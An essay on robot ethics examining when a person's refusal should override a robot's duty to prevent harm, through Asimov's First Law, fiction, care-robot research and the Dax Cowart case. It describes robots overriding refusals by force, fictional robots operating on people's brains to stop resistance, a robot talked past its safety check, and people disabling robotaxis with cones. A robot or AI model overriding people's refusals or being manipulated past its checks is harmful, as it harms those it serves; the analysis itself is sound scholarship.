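# Consent and harm prevention in robots: when a person's refusal should stop a robot from helping

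## The conflict between preventing harm and accepting a refusal

Designers may want a robot that works close to people to notice danger and act on it, as well as avoid accidents. It might remind a patient to take her tablets or get between two people in a fight. Such a robot will eventually try to help someone who does not want help. Deciding what it should do then involves both robotics and the ethics of consent, which came to dominate medical practice during the twentieth century.

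Two cases show why the question is hard. In the first, a care robot brings a patient called Annie a medicine her doctor has prescribed, but she refuses it. Without it, she will develop a non-fatal illness that could be anything from a nuisance to a serious disability. Researchers wrote this case for a survey on what the public would let a robot do after such a refusal.

In the second case, a man is beating a woman in a corridor. A robot rolls between them and closes its arms around him so that she can get away. It does not hurt him. He tells it, "I do not consent to being held."

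Annie and the man have both refused a robot on a matter concerning their own bodies. If the robot accepts their refusals, Annie endangers only herself (a risk to self), while the man endangers the woman (a risk to others).

### The two clauses of Asimov's First Law

The best-known statement that robots should prevent harm comes from fiction. The writer Isaac Asimov and his editor John W. Campbell formulated the Three Laws of Robotics in 1940, and all three first appeared in print in Asimov's story "Runaround" in 1942. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, set them out for computer engineers and thought that they influenced real robotics, "if only subconsciously". They run as follows:

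- First Law: "A robot may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
- Second Law: the robot must do what people tell it to do, unless that would break the First Law.
- Third Law: the robot must keep itself from being destroyed, as far as the other two laws permit.

The First Law contains two rules. Its first clause forbids the robot from harming people, and its second gives the robot a duty to prevent harm to them. Asimov took the idea for the second clause from a satirical couplet by the poet Arthur Hugh Clough: "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive".

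Without the second clause, both cases are easy. The robot puts Annie's tablets back in the drawer and never takes hold of the man in the corridor. It has injured nobody in either case, since the man causes the injury in the corridor. Under the first clause alone, a robot can comply with almost any refusal by keeping still. The second clause makes keeping still a violation in both cases, so the duty and the refusal require opposite things.

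Asimov explored removing the First Law's second clause in "Little Lost Robot". In the story, people work near radiation at doses that are safe for a short time, and robots keep destroying themselves trying to rescue them. Building some robots with only the first clause stops the rescues, but such a robot could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing it can catch it, and then not catch it. A designer who wants a protective robot therefore has a reason to keep the second clause, but keeping it causes problems in ordinary life too. An article in The Conversation describes an elderly person who wants to take a steep walk and would rather risk a fall than live under constant monitoring, but a robot that let her go would break the First Law.

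Consent also matters to the first clause, but there a person's agreement can remove an objection to what the robot does, whereas under the second clause a person's refusal conflicts with what the robot is supposed to do. The law professor Ryan Calo, in Stanford CIS's *Would a BDSM Sex Robot Violate Asimov's First Law of Robotics?*, points out that a boxer commits no battery by hitting an opponent who agreed to the match. He adds that a robot with a literal ban on causing pain could not drag an injured person out of a burning building.

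### Consent, refusal, override and blanket veto

Consent is a person's permission for an act that would otherwise wrong them. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes it as releasing other people from duties. For example, once Annie agrees to an injection, the nurse no longer has a duty not to inject her. The permission covers a particular act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing something to them "under a certain description". Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), who brought the legal doctrine of consent into research on human-robot interaction in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, illustrate this with a restaurant guest who extends his arms when the head waiter asks "May I?" and lets him take his coat. The same gesture would not have permitted the waiter to pat him down.

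A refusal is a person's expressed denial or withdrawal of permission. Withdrawal counts because, as Sarathy and colleagues note, people can revoke consent at any time. A person can refuse without words, as a diner does when she grabs her fork as the robot waiter reaches for the plate. Sarathy and colleagues also describe a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver takes a route that brings back a past trauma. The passenger's silence is not a refusal, though a considerate driver might notice her face and leave the route.

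To override a refusal is to act on or for a person despite it. People in official roles already do this. In one example from Sarathy and colleagues, a police officer keeps a driver at the scene of an accident although the driver demands to leave. Lawyers can classify this as "constructive consent", on the theory that a reasonable person would have agreed. The label is misleading because the driver refused and the officer went ahead anyway, and Sarathy and colleagues call the doctrine controversial. An override that imposes care or protection is forced treatment. A clear example is strapping a patient to a bed for an operation he refuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, current medical practice forbids this even when a capable adult refuses because of a simple misunderstanding of the facts.

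Under a blanket veto, any person's refusal stops any action of the robot, whoever is at risk. Patients have a much narrower veto in medicine. The encyclopedia's entry describes informed consent as a "veto power over some interventions", which holds even against many expert physicians. But it covers only interventions in the patient's own body or private sphere, and it presupposes capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate the decision at hand. It may also give way when other people are in severe danger. A blanket veto has none of these limits, so both Annie and the man in the corridor would have one.

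### Refusing help and giving an order

People often confuse refusing a robot's help with ordering a robot to help with something risky. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* gives an example of the second situation. A household robot is fetching olive oil from the kitchen to dress a salad at the dining table when its busy, distracted owner tells it to pour. The article argues that a robot should be able to question whether a potentially harmful order is a mistake.

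Annie's case is different because a robot that overrides her refusal has to do something to her, possibly with considerable force. A robot that declines to pour the oil uses no force and leaves its owner as she was, still able to pour it herself. The steep walk could be either kind of case. If the walker sets off alone and the robot would have to block the door to stop her, she is refusing interference. If she asks the robot to come along and steady her on the slope, she is giving an order, and a robot that stays at home has not stopped her from walking.

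Asimov's laws do not treat refusals separately from orders. The Second Law covers only orders, so a refusal counts only as an order to stop, and the First Law overrides orders. Clarke observes that this ranking prevents anyone from using a robot as a tool for suicide or self-mutilation. Under the same ranking, a robot would also override Annie's refusal, but it is far from obvious that a robot should treat a person who wants to be left alone the same way as a person who wants help hurting herself. Clarke also quotes an Asimov character who asks whether a robot must follow the orders of a child or a criminal. Even if the answer is no, that would not settle whether they have a say over who touches them.

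A person can refuse something and give an order at the same time. The man is refusing something done to his own body when he says "I do not consent to being held," but he is giving an order about someone else's when he adds "Stand aside and leave her to me." Annie refuses when she says she will not take the medicine and gives an order when she tells the robot to throw the packet away. Her demand that the robot not tell her doctor is harder to classify because she is both refusing to share her private affairs and telling the robot what to do with information it already has.

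Orders also give permission. Sarathy and colleagues observe that a diner who tells a waiter "take my plate" has permitted him to take it. She can give that permission because the plate is hers to hand over. When the man in the corridor orders the robot away, he cannot permit anything on the woman's behalf.

### The dilemma

Suppose a robot has a duty to prevent harm, and people sometimes refuse its help. If the duty outranks every refusal, the robot will treat Annie by force. But if the robot must obey every refusal, the man in the corridor can free himself just by refusing, and the woman loses her protection. A designer who accepts neither result needs a test for which refusals should stop a robot. The robot would have to apply that test quickly, often to strangers.

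### What machines can already do

The milder responses to Annie need no new technology. Chen's *Robôs cuidadores* describes a robot in a care home in Jiangsu, China, that gives alerts when medicine is due, monitors basic vital signs and notifies medical staff of unusual changes in heart rate or breathing. In a similar research scenario in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), an assistive robot reminds rehabilitation patients of their diet at mealtimes and can alert staff when something looks wrong. Even reminders can meet with refusal, as in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), where one situation involves a resident who will not go to a therapy session after the robot reminds her. She can ignore the reminder, but a robot that is able to alert staff could do so over her objection.

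A robot without arms could also coerce Annie if it were connected to a home-automation system. These systems can open and close sliding doors and control appliances, so the robot could keep her in her room or switch off her television until she gave in.

In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot called AIREC pick up a 15 kg medical mannequin from a bed, carry it to a wheelchair and put it down without human intervention. To their knowledge, no humanoid had done this before. The robot's joints limit it to lifting about 35 kg, well below the weight of most adults. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026) that the mannequin's wrists and knees were loosely fastened to make the task easier.

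The robot also worked open-loop, meaning it replayed a stored motion without adjusting to what happened on the way. If a living passenger had said "put me down", the robot would have continued the motion unless someone stopped it. Letting go halfway between bed and chair would drop her, which would count as injuring her under the first clause of Asimov's law. To accept her refusal at that point, the robot would have to find a safe way to end the lift.

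During training in simulation, Miller and colleagues applied random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the human model's chest, because patients with motor impairments may have spasms or tremors. The resulting control program held the body closer and more securely. This is a sensible response to a spasm, but a person struggling to get down also pushes, and training with random forces gives the program no way to distinguish the two.

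Machines that move real patients are simpler, and staff stand beside them. The company Able Innovations (2026) announced in March that Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts had become the first American hospital to adopt its ALTA Platform, which it says transfers patients sideways between beds and tables with one staff member present. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) describes a September showcase in Seoul where developers presented a feeding unit and a bed that automatically shifts a patient's posture to prevent pressure sores.

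As far as public reports show, robots do not yet hold people who resist, even on police duty. Hangzhou put 15 humanoid robots on its streets in May 2026 to direct traffic and spot violations, but Popa (2026), in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, reports that human officers still handle enforcement.

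## How a duty to prevent harm leads to forced treatment

A robot that followed Asimov's laws to the letter would make Annie take her medicine. The argument runs:

1. A robot must prevent serious harm to people whenever it can.
2. Annie's illness, if it goes untreated, is a serious harm.
3. Annie's refusal is an order telling the robot to stop.
4. A robot must disobey any order that conflicts with preventing harm.
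5. Only force will get the medicine into Annie.
6. So the robot must treat Annie by force.

The duty to prevent serious harm is a slightly milder version of the second clause of Asimov's First Law, which covers any harm. Asimov's laws treat a refusal as an order and rank orders below preventing harm, so a robot following them would override Annie's refusal. It would do so whether or not she understands her illness, because the laws contain no test of capacity. The robot would override a retired doctor who has read the research just as it would override a patient too confused to follow the question.

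The First Law's first clause still forbids the robot to injure Annie. Holding down a struggling patient can break bones, so the clause might stop a clumsy robot from treating her by force. Better engineering removes this protection, the main one that Asimov's laws give Annie against force, because a robot with a soft, accurate grip could hold her down without injuring her.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who finds it unacceptable has to give up at least one of them.

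### Williamson's humanoids

Jack Williamson took the same reasoning much further in "With Folded Hands", a story published in Astounding (1947) five years after Asimov's laws first appeared in full. Small black robots called humanoids open an agency in the town of Two Rivers under the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They work for free and soon replace the police officers and bank tellers. They also forbid anything that might put a person in danger. The main character, Underhill, sells simpler machines and loses his business to the humanoids. At the end of the story, he sits with his hands folded because they have left him nothing to do.

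Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* argues that the motto makes the same basic points as Asimov's laws in fewer words. The comparison is fair, except that Asimov ranked his laws openly, whereas the motto mentions obedience before protection and gives no ranking. The people of Two Rivers therefore don't learn that protection outranks obedience until the humanoids stop obeying them.

When people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the wish to rebel. They do this to their inventor, Sledge, who built them to help humanity after his earlier discovery led to a war that destroyed his planet. Sledge tries to stop them and fails. After the surgery, he has no memory of his past and says he is happy. The duty to prevent harm supports the operation, because if refusals get in the way of preventing harm, a robot with that duty has a reason to stop people from wanting to refuse.

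### A robot that restrains an old person

In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Sharkey and Sharkey reach a similar worry from a much more everyday example. They imagine a home robot that recognises dangers such as an overflowing bath or a cooker left on. At first it only warns the old woman who lives there. A later version turns the cooker off itself, or gently restrains her when she climbs on a chair to get something from a cupboard. They call this a possible "slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics", and write that a system that locked the door whenever she tried to go out could amount to imprisonment at home without trial.

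A slippery-slope argument is weak unless there is a reason one step would lead to the next. Here the reason is that the First Law sets no limit on how far a robot should go to reduce a risk. If a robot must protect someone from the chair because it is dangerous, it must also protect them from the stairs and the street.

*The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) accepts that robots should sometimes be used to restrain people. It says that a person operating a robot would be irresponsible not to use it to stop a child or an old person from walking into heavy traffic. The paper expresses more doubt about a robot acting on its own, because the robot would have to classify activities as dangerous or safe. It might take doughnuts from a child to prevent obesity, or a bottle of alcohol from an old woman in case she got drunk and fell.

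Sharkey and Sharkey also reject the idea that a duty of care permits any means of carrying it out, even though a straitjacket in a padded room would keep almost anyone safe. They describe an old woman opening a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives. A carer should not normally restrain her, but restraint may be obligatory if doctors have diagnosed severe suicidal tendencies. If she has dementia but is well enough to live at home, even a warning could be inappropriate. The knives are equally sharp in every case, so a robot that considered only the danger they pose would get some of these cases wrong. Legal procedures govern when human carers can restrict someone's liberty, and a robot that simply blocked the door would bypass them.

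### A First Law robot in a simulation

In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) programmed a robot to guard an accident-prone human. The team were master's students at the University of Bergen in Norway and their supervisor. The robot's world was a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of them lava. The human and the robot each had a goal tile and moved one tile at a time, never diagonally, and the human went first. Both planned their routes with A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest path. The human took the shortest path even if it crossed lava.

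The students had to translate the First Law into terms that a program could use:

- To injure a human is to move onto the human's tile.
- To allow a human to come to harm is to let the human step onto a dangerous tile.
- Inaction is making no attempt to stop the human.

The robot could stop the human only by standing in the way. Before each move the robot made, a separate part of the program predicted what would happen to the human and either approved the move or called for a new plan. The robot had to infer where the human was going from the direction the human faced and the distance to the nearest lava. A distance of six tiles counted as low danger, and four or fewer as high danger. When there was only one human to protect, the robot set off to intercept them at low danger.

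In the run the students describe in most detail, the robot left its own route after the human's fourth move, blocked the way to the lava, and then returned to its task. They also tried a smaller grid with two humans. There the robot helped whichever human was in greater danger, and in the run they illustrate, it failed to save one of them.

The result that matters most for Annie came from a variation on the first set-up. The students left only two lava tiles and moved the human's goal so that the path never touched them. The robot still tried to stop the human, because the path passed close to the lava. It broke no part of the First Law by interfering with someone who was in no danger. The students could make such mistakes rarer by shrinking the distance at which the robot reacts, but the robot would then sometimes react too late to save a human who was heading for lava. They describe individual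 runs and give no success rates, so the experiment doesn't show how often either error would occur.

The human in the simulation could not refuse because the students left out the Second Law. The human had no way to give the robot an order, even to tell it that it had misread the route. Alvarez and colleagues add that including the Second Law would not have helped, because the robot would have ignored an order to stop a rescue, judging that it conflicted with the First Law. The same reasoning leads to force in Annie's case.

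### Which premises fail

Annie's illness may turn out to be only a nuisance, but Asimov's wording sets no minimum level of harm, so the robot would still have to act. Requiring serious harm is an obvious improvement, and it would let the child keep the doughnuts. But the robot would still treat Annie against her will if her illness turned out to be disabling.

The robot also has to predict that harm. Alvarez and colleagues point out that a plan with a good chance of success may be enough for a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, but not for a law that forbids the robot to let any harm happen. A designer can replace that absolute demand with a probability threshold. The robot would then leave many people alone, but again not those who refuse treatment for a probable and serious illness.

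The claim that only force will work is often false. *Granny and the robots* describes a real smart home that a research team led by Orpwood designed for a man with dementia. If he left the cooker or the taps on for some time, the system turned them off, but he could override it. If he went near the apartment door at night, it played a recording of his daughter's voice encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, it alerted care staff in the building. It never locked him in. A robot could likewise explain the medicine to Annie again or ask what bothers her about it. A good designer would make it try these first, but Annie may still refuse, and then only force will work.

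It is hard to avoid ranking harm prevention above orders, even though that ranking seems the natural thing to change. *Granny and the robots* asks whether a robot should throw an old person off a balcony if she asks it to. Almost everyone would want the robot to refuse, but it would comply if it put orders first.

The argument goes wrong in its remaining claim, that Annie's refusal is only an order. The balcony request is an order, but Annie is withholding permission, and no ranking of orders can give the robot that permission. A nurse who lacks a patient's consent to an injection still lacks it after the head of the hospital tells her to go ahead.

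Giving up this claim is not enough, though. A designer could accept that refusals differ from orders and still rank harm prevention above both, and the robot would again use force. The duty itself has to change. Most duties to help people limit the means that may be used. A surgeon has a duty to save her patients, but she may not take a kidney from a hospital visitor who says no, even if a patient will die without it. If a robot's duty is to prevent harm by permissible means, Annie's refusal can rule out force, but the robot must still do whatever else it can for her. This also fits Sharkey and Sharkey's view that a duty of care does not justify every means.

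### Whether consent changes what counts as harm

Someone might try to avoid the conflict by defining harm more carefully. Surgeons cut people open, but few people think the First Law should stop a robot surgeon from operating. In Stanford CIS's discussion of robots and requested pain, the philosopher Patrick Lin offers two explanations for such cases, with very different consequences for Annie.

His first explanation is net harm. It hurts when a dentist drills a child's tooth, but the treatment spares the child something worse. Consent plays no part in this explanation, since the child may be objecting loudly. If harm always means net harm, forcing the medicine on Annie does not harm her as long as the benefits outweigh the distress.

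Lin's other explanation depends on what the person wants. He says a robot does not wrong someone who asks it to inflict pain, but it violates their autonomy, and so wrongs them, if it carries on despite their protests and without good reason. The phrase "without good reason" lets a paternalist argue that preventing a disability is a very good reason to ignore the protests.

These explanations use "harm" in different senses. It can mean making a person worse off or wronging them. A surgical incision leaves a patient worse off for a while even if she consents to it, but her consent changes whether the surgeon wrongs her.

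The distinction between being made worse off and being wronged also matters for the duty to prevent harm. If Annie refuses her medicine and falls ill, her refusal does not make the illness any less bad for her, and a robot that measures harm by her health will record a failure. But the robot has not wronged her by leaving her alone. The First Law uses "harm" for both, so a robot following it cannot tell a person it has failed from a person whose decision it has accepted.

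### Counting lost autonomy as a harm

Alvarez and colleagues instead suggest extending the concept of harm to include lost autonomy, and perhaps lost privacy and unfair treatment. They observe that a robot could keep its owners safe by never letting them leave the house, or by frightening them into staying there, without breaking Asimov's laws.

The extension is an improvement. In the simulation, the robot was not penalized for blocking a human who was in no danger. If blocking people counted as harm, the robot would have a reason to hold back when the danger was slight. It would also have to give Annie's refusal some weight, which would benefit her.

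However, the robot would then weigh the harm of forcing her against the harm of her illness, and it would force treatment on her if the illness were bad enough. Her refusal would therefore protect her least in the worst illnesses, when people's decisions matter most to them. This comparison could even favour force for the sake of her autonomy, if a few minutes of restraint now prevented a disability that would limit her choices for years. Many people think that a refusal settles what others may do to a person's body, rather than being just one harm to weigh against others.

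The students raise the problem that people see autonomy differently. One person experiences as help what another experiences as a violation, so users would have to specify part of the law for themselves. The law would then no longer be simple or universal, which was much of its appeal. Measuring harm by what people perceive creates another problem. Suppose Annie refuses calmly and would not be very upset if the robot ignored her, while her neighbour would be furious. The robot would have more reason to respect the neighbour's refusal, though both refused equally clearly. Williamson's Sledge is an even worse case, because after his operation he perceives no harm at all.

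A designer could avoid the weighing by counting lost autonomy as an injury under the First Law's first clause, so that overriding a refusal would injure the person. If the ban on injuring people took priority over the duty to protect them, no illness could then justify forcing treatment on Annie. But holding the man in the corridor also overrides a refusal, so the same ban would make the robot let go of him while he was still trying to reach the woman.

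### Dax Cowart

Dax Cowart's case is a hard test of whether a good enough result can justify forced treatment afterwards. His result was very good, and he still said that his doctors had wronged him.

In the summer of 1973, a propane gas explosion in Texas killed Cowart's father and burned more than two-thirds of Cowart's body, leaving him blind and without the use of his hands. For more than a year, hospital staff gave him extremely painful treatments while he physically fought them and demanded that they stop and let him die. The hospital called in a psychiatrist to declare him incompetent. That psychiatrist and a second one both found him competent, but the hospital continued the treatment.

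Cowart later became a lawyer, and in 1996 he discussed the case in public with the law professor Robert Burt. *Confronting Death* (1998) records that by then he thought himself happier than most people. He admitted that he had been wrong to think that life as a blind and disfigured man would not be worth living. Yet he was not glad that the doctors had treated him by force. He said that if the same thing happened again, even knowing what he now knew, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die.

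He gave two separate reasons. One is the pain, which he called "pure hell". Judging the treatment by its happy ending leaves out the year he spent undergoing it. He didn't feel that life was really worth living until about seven years after the explosion, and he tried to kill himself twice in that time. His objection here is that the doctors' supporters have counted the outcomes badly, not that outcomes don't matter. Someone could reply that several decades of happiness outweigh even those years.

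His other reason, which does not depend on the total, was that freedom has to include the right to make wrong choices sometimes. On this view, being correct about his future would not have given his doctors the right to treat him.

Cowart could complain only because the doctors had kept him alive, as their defenders may point out. But this shows only that the force did him some good, which he never denied. Other patients might be grateful for the same treatment, but their gratitude would not help a robot decide, because it would come years too late. And if a patient's later approval could justify force, Cowart's later disapproval should count against it.

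A First Law robot in that burn ward would have continued the treatment, as the staff did. It would also have had a duty to do something about his pain, which the hospital largely failed to do. Cowart said that pain was his overriding reason for refusing and that more could have been done about it. The staff had been using force on him, though they could sometimes persuade him. When the director of the burn ward later wanted to operate on his fingers, Cowart refused, and a medical student who visited him daily asked why. He eventually agreed to the surgery after the director promised him as much pain relief as was safe, a promise the director kept.

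Burt concluded from such conversations that a doctor who hears a refusal of life-saving treatment should ask for reasons, argue if necessary, and ask for time to fix what the patient finds unbearable. Cowart largely agreed, but wanted a limit of no more than a day for patients in pain like his. He doubted that doctors would let a patient go before whatever deadline the rules allowed. The limit matters more with a robot, because it could keep arguing all night, while human carers have a reason to stop in what Burt described as the enormous burden of staying with such a patient.

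### The case for hard paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with people for their own good. Soft paternalists allow it only when a person may be uninformed, not acting freely or incapable of making the choice. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to interfere with a valid choice too, and their case is better than Cowart's story might suggest.

Capable adults make predictable mistakes about their own futures. Burt argued that people who have never known anyone with a serious disability tend to underestimate how good life with a disability can be. Cowart had feared that he would end up selling pencils on a street corner. His doctors were better placed than he was to know what burn patients could go on to do, even though two psychiatrists had found him competent.

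Some mistakes also can't be corrected. A person who dies because they refused treatment can make no further choices, and a severe disability can leave a person with far fewer. Caring about people's control over their lives is therefore a reason to protect their future control as well as their present wishes. Jenkins and Draper (2015), writing about care robots, conclude that it can be right to limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term.

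Finally, many societies already accept some hard paternalism. Seat-belt laws apply even to drivers who understand the risks. Wearing a belt is a minor inconvenience that can prevent a lifelong injury. A hard paternalist can fairly ask why the robot shouldn't use a moment's force on Annie if that would spare her a serious disability.

These arguments have some weight, especially when the interference is brief and the loss would be permanent, but they justify much less force than the First Law requires. The law does not limit how long the robot may continue or how much the person may suffer, so it permits more than a year of what Cowart went through just as it permits holding someone's sleeve for a second. Cowart's mistake about disability is not a good reason to override him either, because he refused mainly because of his pain, and nobody knew more about that than he did. Burt thought the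 mistake was important but still said that the final choice belonged to the patient.

Forcing treatment on Annie also differs from requiring seat belts because the robot would have to touch her. The police may fine a driver who leaves her belt off, but they do not hold her down and fasten it. Annie's treatment may also need to be repeated. If she is prescribed a tablet a day, a robot that is allowed to force the first one on her would force another on her the next day.

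## How a veto for everyone serves dangerous people

A designer who is appalled by what happened to Dax Cowart might build a robot that stops whenever anyone refuses it. This robot would leave Annie's tablets in their packet. But the man in the corridor refuses too, and the same rule makes the robot let go of him:

1. Every person's refusal binds the robot, whoever is at risk.
2. An attacker can refuse as easily as anyone else.
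3. All the attacker needs from the robot is that it do nothing.
4. So the attacker controls the robot in the one respect that matters to him.

If a robot must obey everyone's refusal, an attacker can make it release him just by saying he does not want to be held. He would be telling the truth, so even a robot that could detect insincerity perfectly would have to let him go.

Some wrongdoers need only the robot's inaction, but others need its help. A burglar who wants the robot to unlock the front door has to order it to do so, and a veto is no use to him until he is inside, when he can forbid the robot to ring the police. A man who is already beating someone needs no help from the robot. A blanket veto therefore favours people who can do the harm by themselves, such as anyone much stronger than their victim.

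### From veto to command

When a robot has few options, vetoes can give a person as much control over it as commands. Suppose the robot in the corridor can stand still, call for help, shield the woman or restrain the man. If the man may veto any three of these, he can make the robot do the fourth. The same is true of anyone who may veto all but one of a robot's options and choose which one remains.

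A blanket veto lets a person stop a robot's actions but not force it to act, because standing still is not an action and so cannot be vetoed. The man can rule out calling for help, shielding and restraining, which leaves the robot standing still. He cannot use the veto to make it call for help, but he does not want it to, so this limit does not hinder him.

The woman has the same veto as the man, but the rule helps only him, because he wants the robot to do nothing. Her veto can stop the robot from shielding her but can't make it do so. If she says "Don't leave me alone with him", she is asking the robot to act, and the man's veto blocks it.

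Suppose the designer also lets people veto standing still. If the woman vetoes that and the man vetoes everything else, the robot has no options left, and the designer needs a rule for breaking the tie. If the rule is to stand still, the man gets his way again. If the robot does anything else, it overrides his refusal, and the veto is no longer a blanket one. The designer could instead let him refuse only when he is the one at risk, but that also gives up the blanket veto.

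The man cannot veto a call the robot has already made, which gives the woman a little protection. But if he knows how the robot works, he can refuse in advance. He could tell it at breakfast not to touch him or call anyone that day, whatever it sees.

A designer might exempt speech from the veto so that the robot could at least protest. Some evidence suggests that protests can work. Scientific American describes an experiment in which people told a small humanoid robot to knock down three towers of aluminium cans, one of which it had just built. When the robot complied without complaint, everyone had it knock down its own tower. When it objected and finally made sobbing noises, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. These people only wanted the tower down because the researchers had told them to, so a designer can learn little from the result about whether a protest would stop a man who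 is already hitting someone.

### Cars that anyone can stop

San Francisco's driverless taxis do not obey spoken refusals from people in the street, but they stop for anyone standing in front of them, which in effect gives everyone a veto on driving away. In 2024, KQED reported that two men had trapped a passenger, Amina V., in a Waymo taxi while they demanded her phone number. She told the SF Standard that one of them stood in front of the car to make it stop completely (*Viral video captures men trapping woman in Waymo*, 2024).

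Hoodline (2026) lists similar incidents. In one, a man covered a taxi's sensors while passengers were inside. In another, vandals spray-painted a taxi with three women in it. During an attack in January 2026, a passenger named Fulop could only wait on the phone with Waymo's support line. Each time, the car stopped and stayed put.

Stopping for pedestrians is still the right rule for a car, because a car that drove at people who looked threatening would eventually kill someone harmless. A handful of news stories show that attackers notice when a machine will stop for anyone and can exploit this without technical skill, but they cannot show how often such attacks happen.

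Pranksters and protesters also notice when anyone can stop a robot. Fortune (2023) reported on the "Week of Cone", when activists in San Francisco posted a video showing people how to disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood. They objected that the taxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and told viewers to choose empty cars.

### Obeying only authorised users

The natural fix is to give the robot a list of people whose orders and refusals count. Something like this is necessary for orders. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that nobody expects computers to obey everyone who comes across them, and that the result would be destructive chaos if they did.

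The list works well against a prankster. Scientific American describes a hypothetical care robot that takes an elderly woman to a park, where she falls asleep on a bench. A passer-by tells the robot to go and buy him a pizza, and it leaves her alone. A robot with a list would stay. The list would also stop him from forbidding the robot to steady her when she stood up. A blanket veto would allow him to do that, though it alone would not let him send the robot for pizza.

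But the list also excludes strangers who have good reason to refuse. If the robot in the park mistakes a jogger for a thief and grabs his arm, it ignores his "let go" because nobody registered him. He should have a say in whether a robot holds his arm, regardless of who owns the robot.

Now suppose that the corridor is in the man's own flat and that he bought the robot. He is the authorised user, perhaps the only one. Under the list, the attacker now has the veto and his victim doesn't. This is plausible for a household robot, since the people it sees fighting will often live together. Workplaces have a similar problem. Scientific American describes a disgruntled employee who knows what a factory robot's sensors miss, tricks it into causing havoc and makes it look like a malfunction.

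Registering the woman as well does not help if either person can stop the robot alone, because the man could still stop it. The designer could require both to agree before the robot stops. That would protect the woman, but in Annie's home it would let her refuse her tablets only if her husband agreed.

### Briggs and Scheutz's five tests

A robot could check what an order would lead to as well as who gave it. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed that a robot should accept an order only if it passes five tests:

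- **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do what the speaker wants.
- **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
- **Goal priority and timing:** it can do it now.
- **Social role and obligation:** its relationship to the speaker obliges it to do it.
- **Normative permissibility:** doing it would not violate any principle.

They programmed parts of this into a small humanoid robot called a Nao. For social roles, they gave it two ranks of human. A supervisor could give it ordinary orders, and only an administrator could give it certain reserved ones. For permissibility, they gave it one principle, that it may decline to do anything that could possibly harm any agent, human or robot. The main rule combines the two:

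obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot α adopts the goal φ if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone.

The man's order, "Stand aside and leave her to me," passes the knowledge and capacity tests, because the robot knows how to roll out of the way and its wheels work. The order might fail the timing test if the robot ranked protecting the woman above any new goal, but Briggs and Scheutz do not describe such a ranking. It fails the social-role test if the man is a stranger. If he owns the robot, he is presumably its supervisor, and the order passes.

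Permissibility is the only remaining condition that could stop an abusive owner. Its principle covers the woman, since "any agent" includes her, but the program can classify an action as harmful only if it has a rule linking that action to harm. The rule Briggs and Scheutz spell out concerns the robot walking off an edge. Rolling two metres to the left hurts nobody by itself, so the designer would have to add a rule that counts harm the robot could have prevented as an effect of moving aside. This would in effect add the second clause of Asimov's First Law to the safety test.

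The man could then try talking his way past the test. In the best-known demonstration, the Nao stood near the edge of a table and declined an order to walk forward because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that it was unsafe. The person then said, "I will catch you," and gave the order again, and the robot walked. The speaker's word alone removed the objection, and Scientific American concedes that a malicious person could have tricked the robot into damaging itself. In the corridor, the man would say, "I'm not going to touch her," and if the robot believed him, the woman would suffer.

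The roboticist Matthias Scheutz discusses this kind of deception in The Conversation's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*. In his example, a child pretends to play catch with a robot, then ducks so that the ball flies out of a window. He concludes that robots have to consider the intentions of the people instructing them, and says that his lab's programs are still a long way from handling such cases.

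More recent research has mostly studied orders that are dangerous to carry out. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) simulated a robot that receives commands of uncertain risk from a human partner, such as carrying boiling oil near children or lifting a crate that is too heavy. The robot can comply, refuse in several styles, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. A program that blocked compliance with high-risk commands eliminated unsafe compliance. But a good score in this simulation would not show that a robot could handle a man who orders it to stand aside. To refuse that order, the robot has to keep acting against him, whereas it can refuse to lift a crate by leaving it on the floor.

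The tests cause a further problem for Annie. If her hospital supervises the robot and she tells it to leave her alone, her words fail the social-role test because she has no authority over it. With the added rule about preventable harm, they also fail the permissibility test, because leaving her alone could make her ill. The tests that stop the attacker also block Annie's refusal, because they treat it as an order that she must be entitled to give.

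### Why anyone may stop a factory machine

The best argument for a blanket veto comes from factories. Many industrial machines have a red emergency-stop button that anyone nearby can press, including a cleaner or a visitor. Nobody checks who they are first, because the machine is the source of the danger and stopping it usually removes the danger. If a press has caught someone's hand, there is no time to find the supervisor, and an unnecessary stop loses only some production. A blanket veto would give people the same protection from a robot by letting them stop it with speech, which is useful to someone who cannot reach a button because the robot is holding their arms.

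The EU's Machinery Regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also requires certain movable guards to give a stop command when someone opens them. If part of a protective device fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. On machines that lift people, the passengers' controls must override all other controls except the emergency stop. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027.

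The same regulation has rules for cases where stopping creates a danger. A lifting machine must not let its load fall freely when the operator stops using it. A lift must not brake so sharply that it hurts the people inside. If it stops between floors and people could fall out, the doors must stay closed, even if a passenger would rather risk climbing out. Engineers value stopping because it usually makes people safer, and where it would not, they design the machine to keep holding its load or keep its doors closed.

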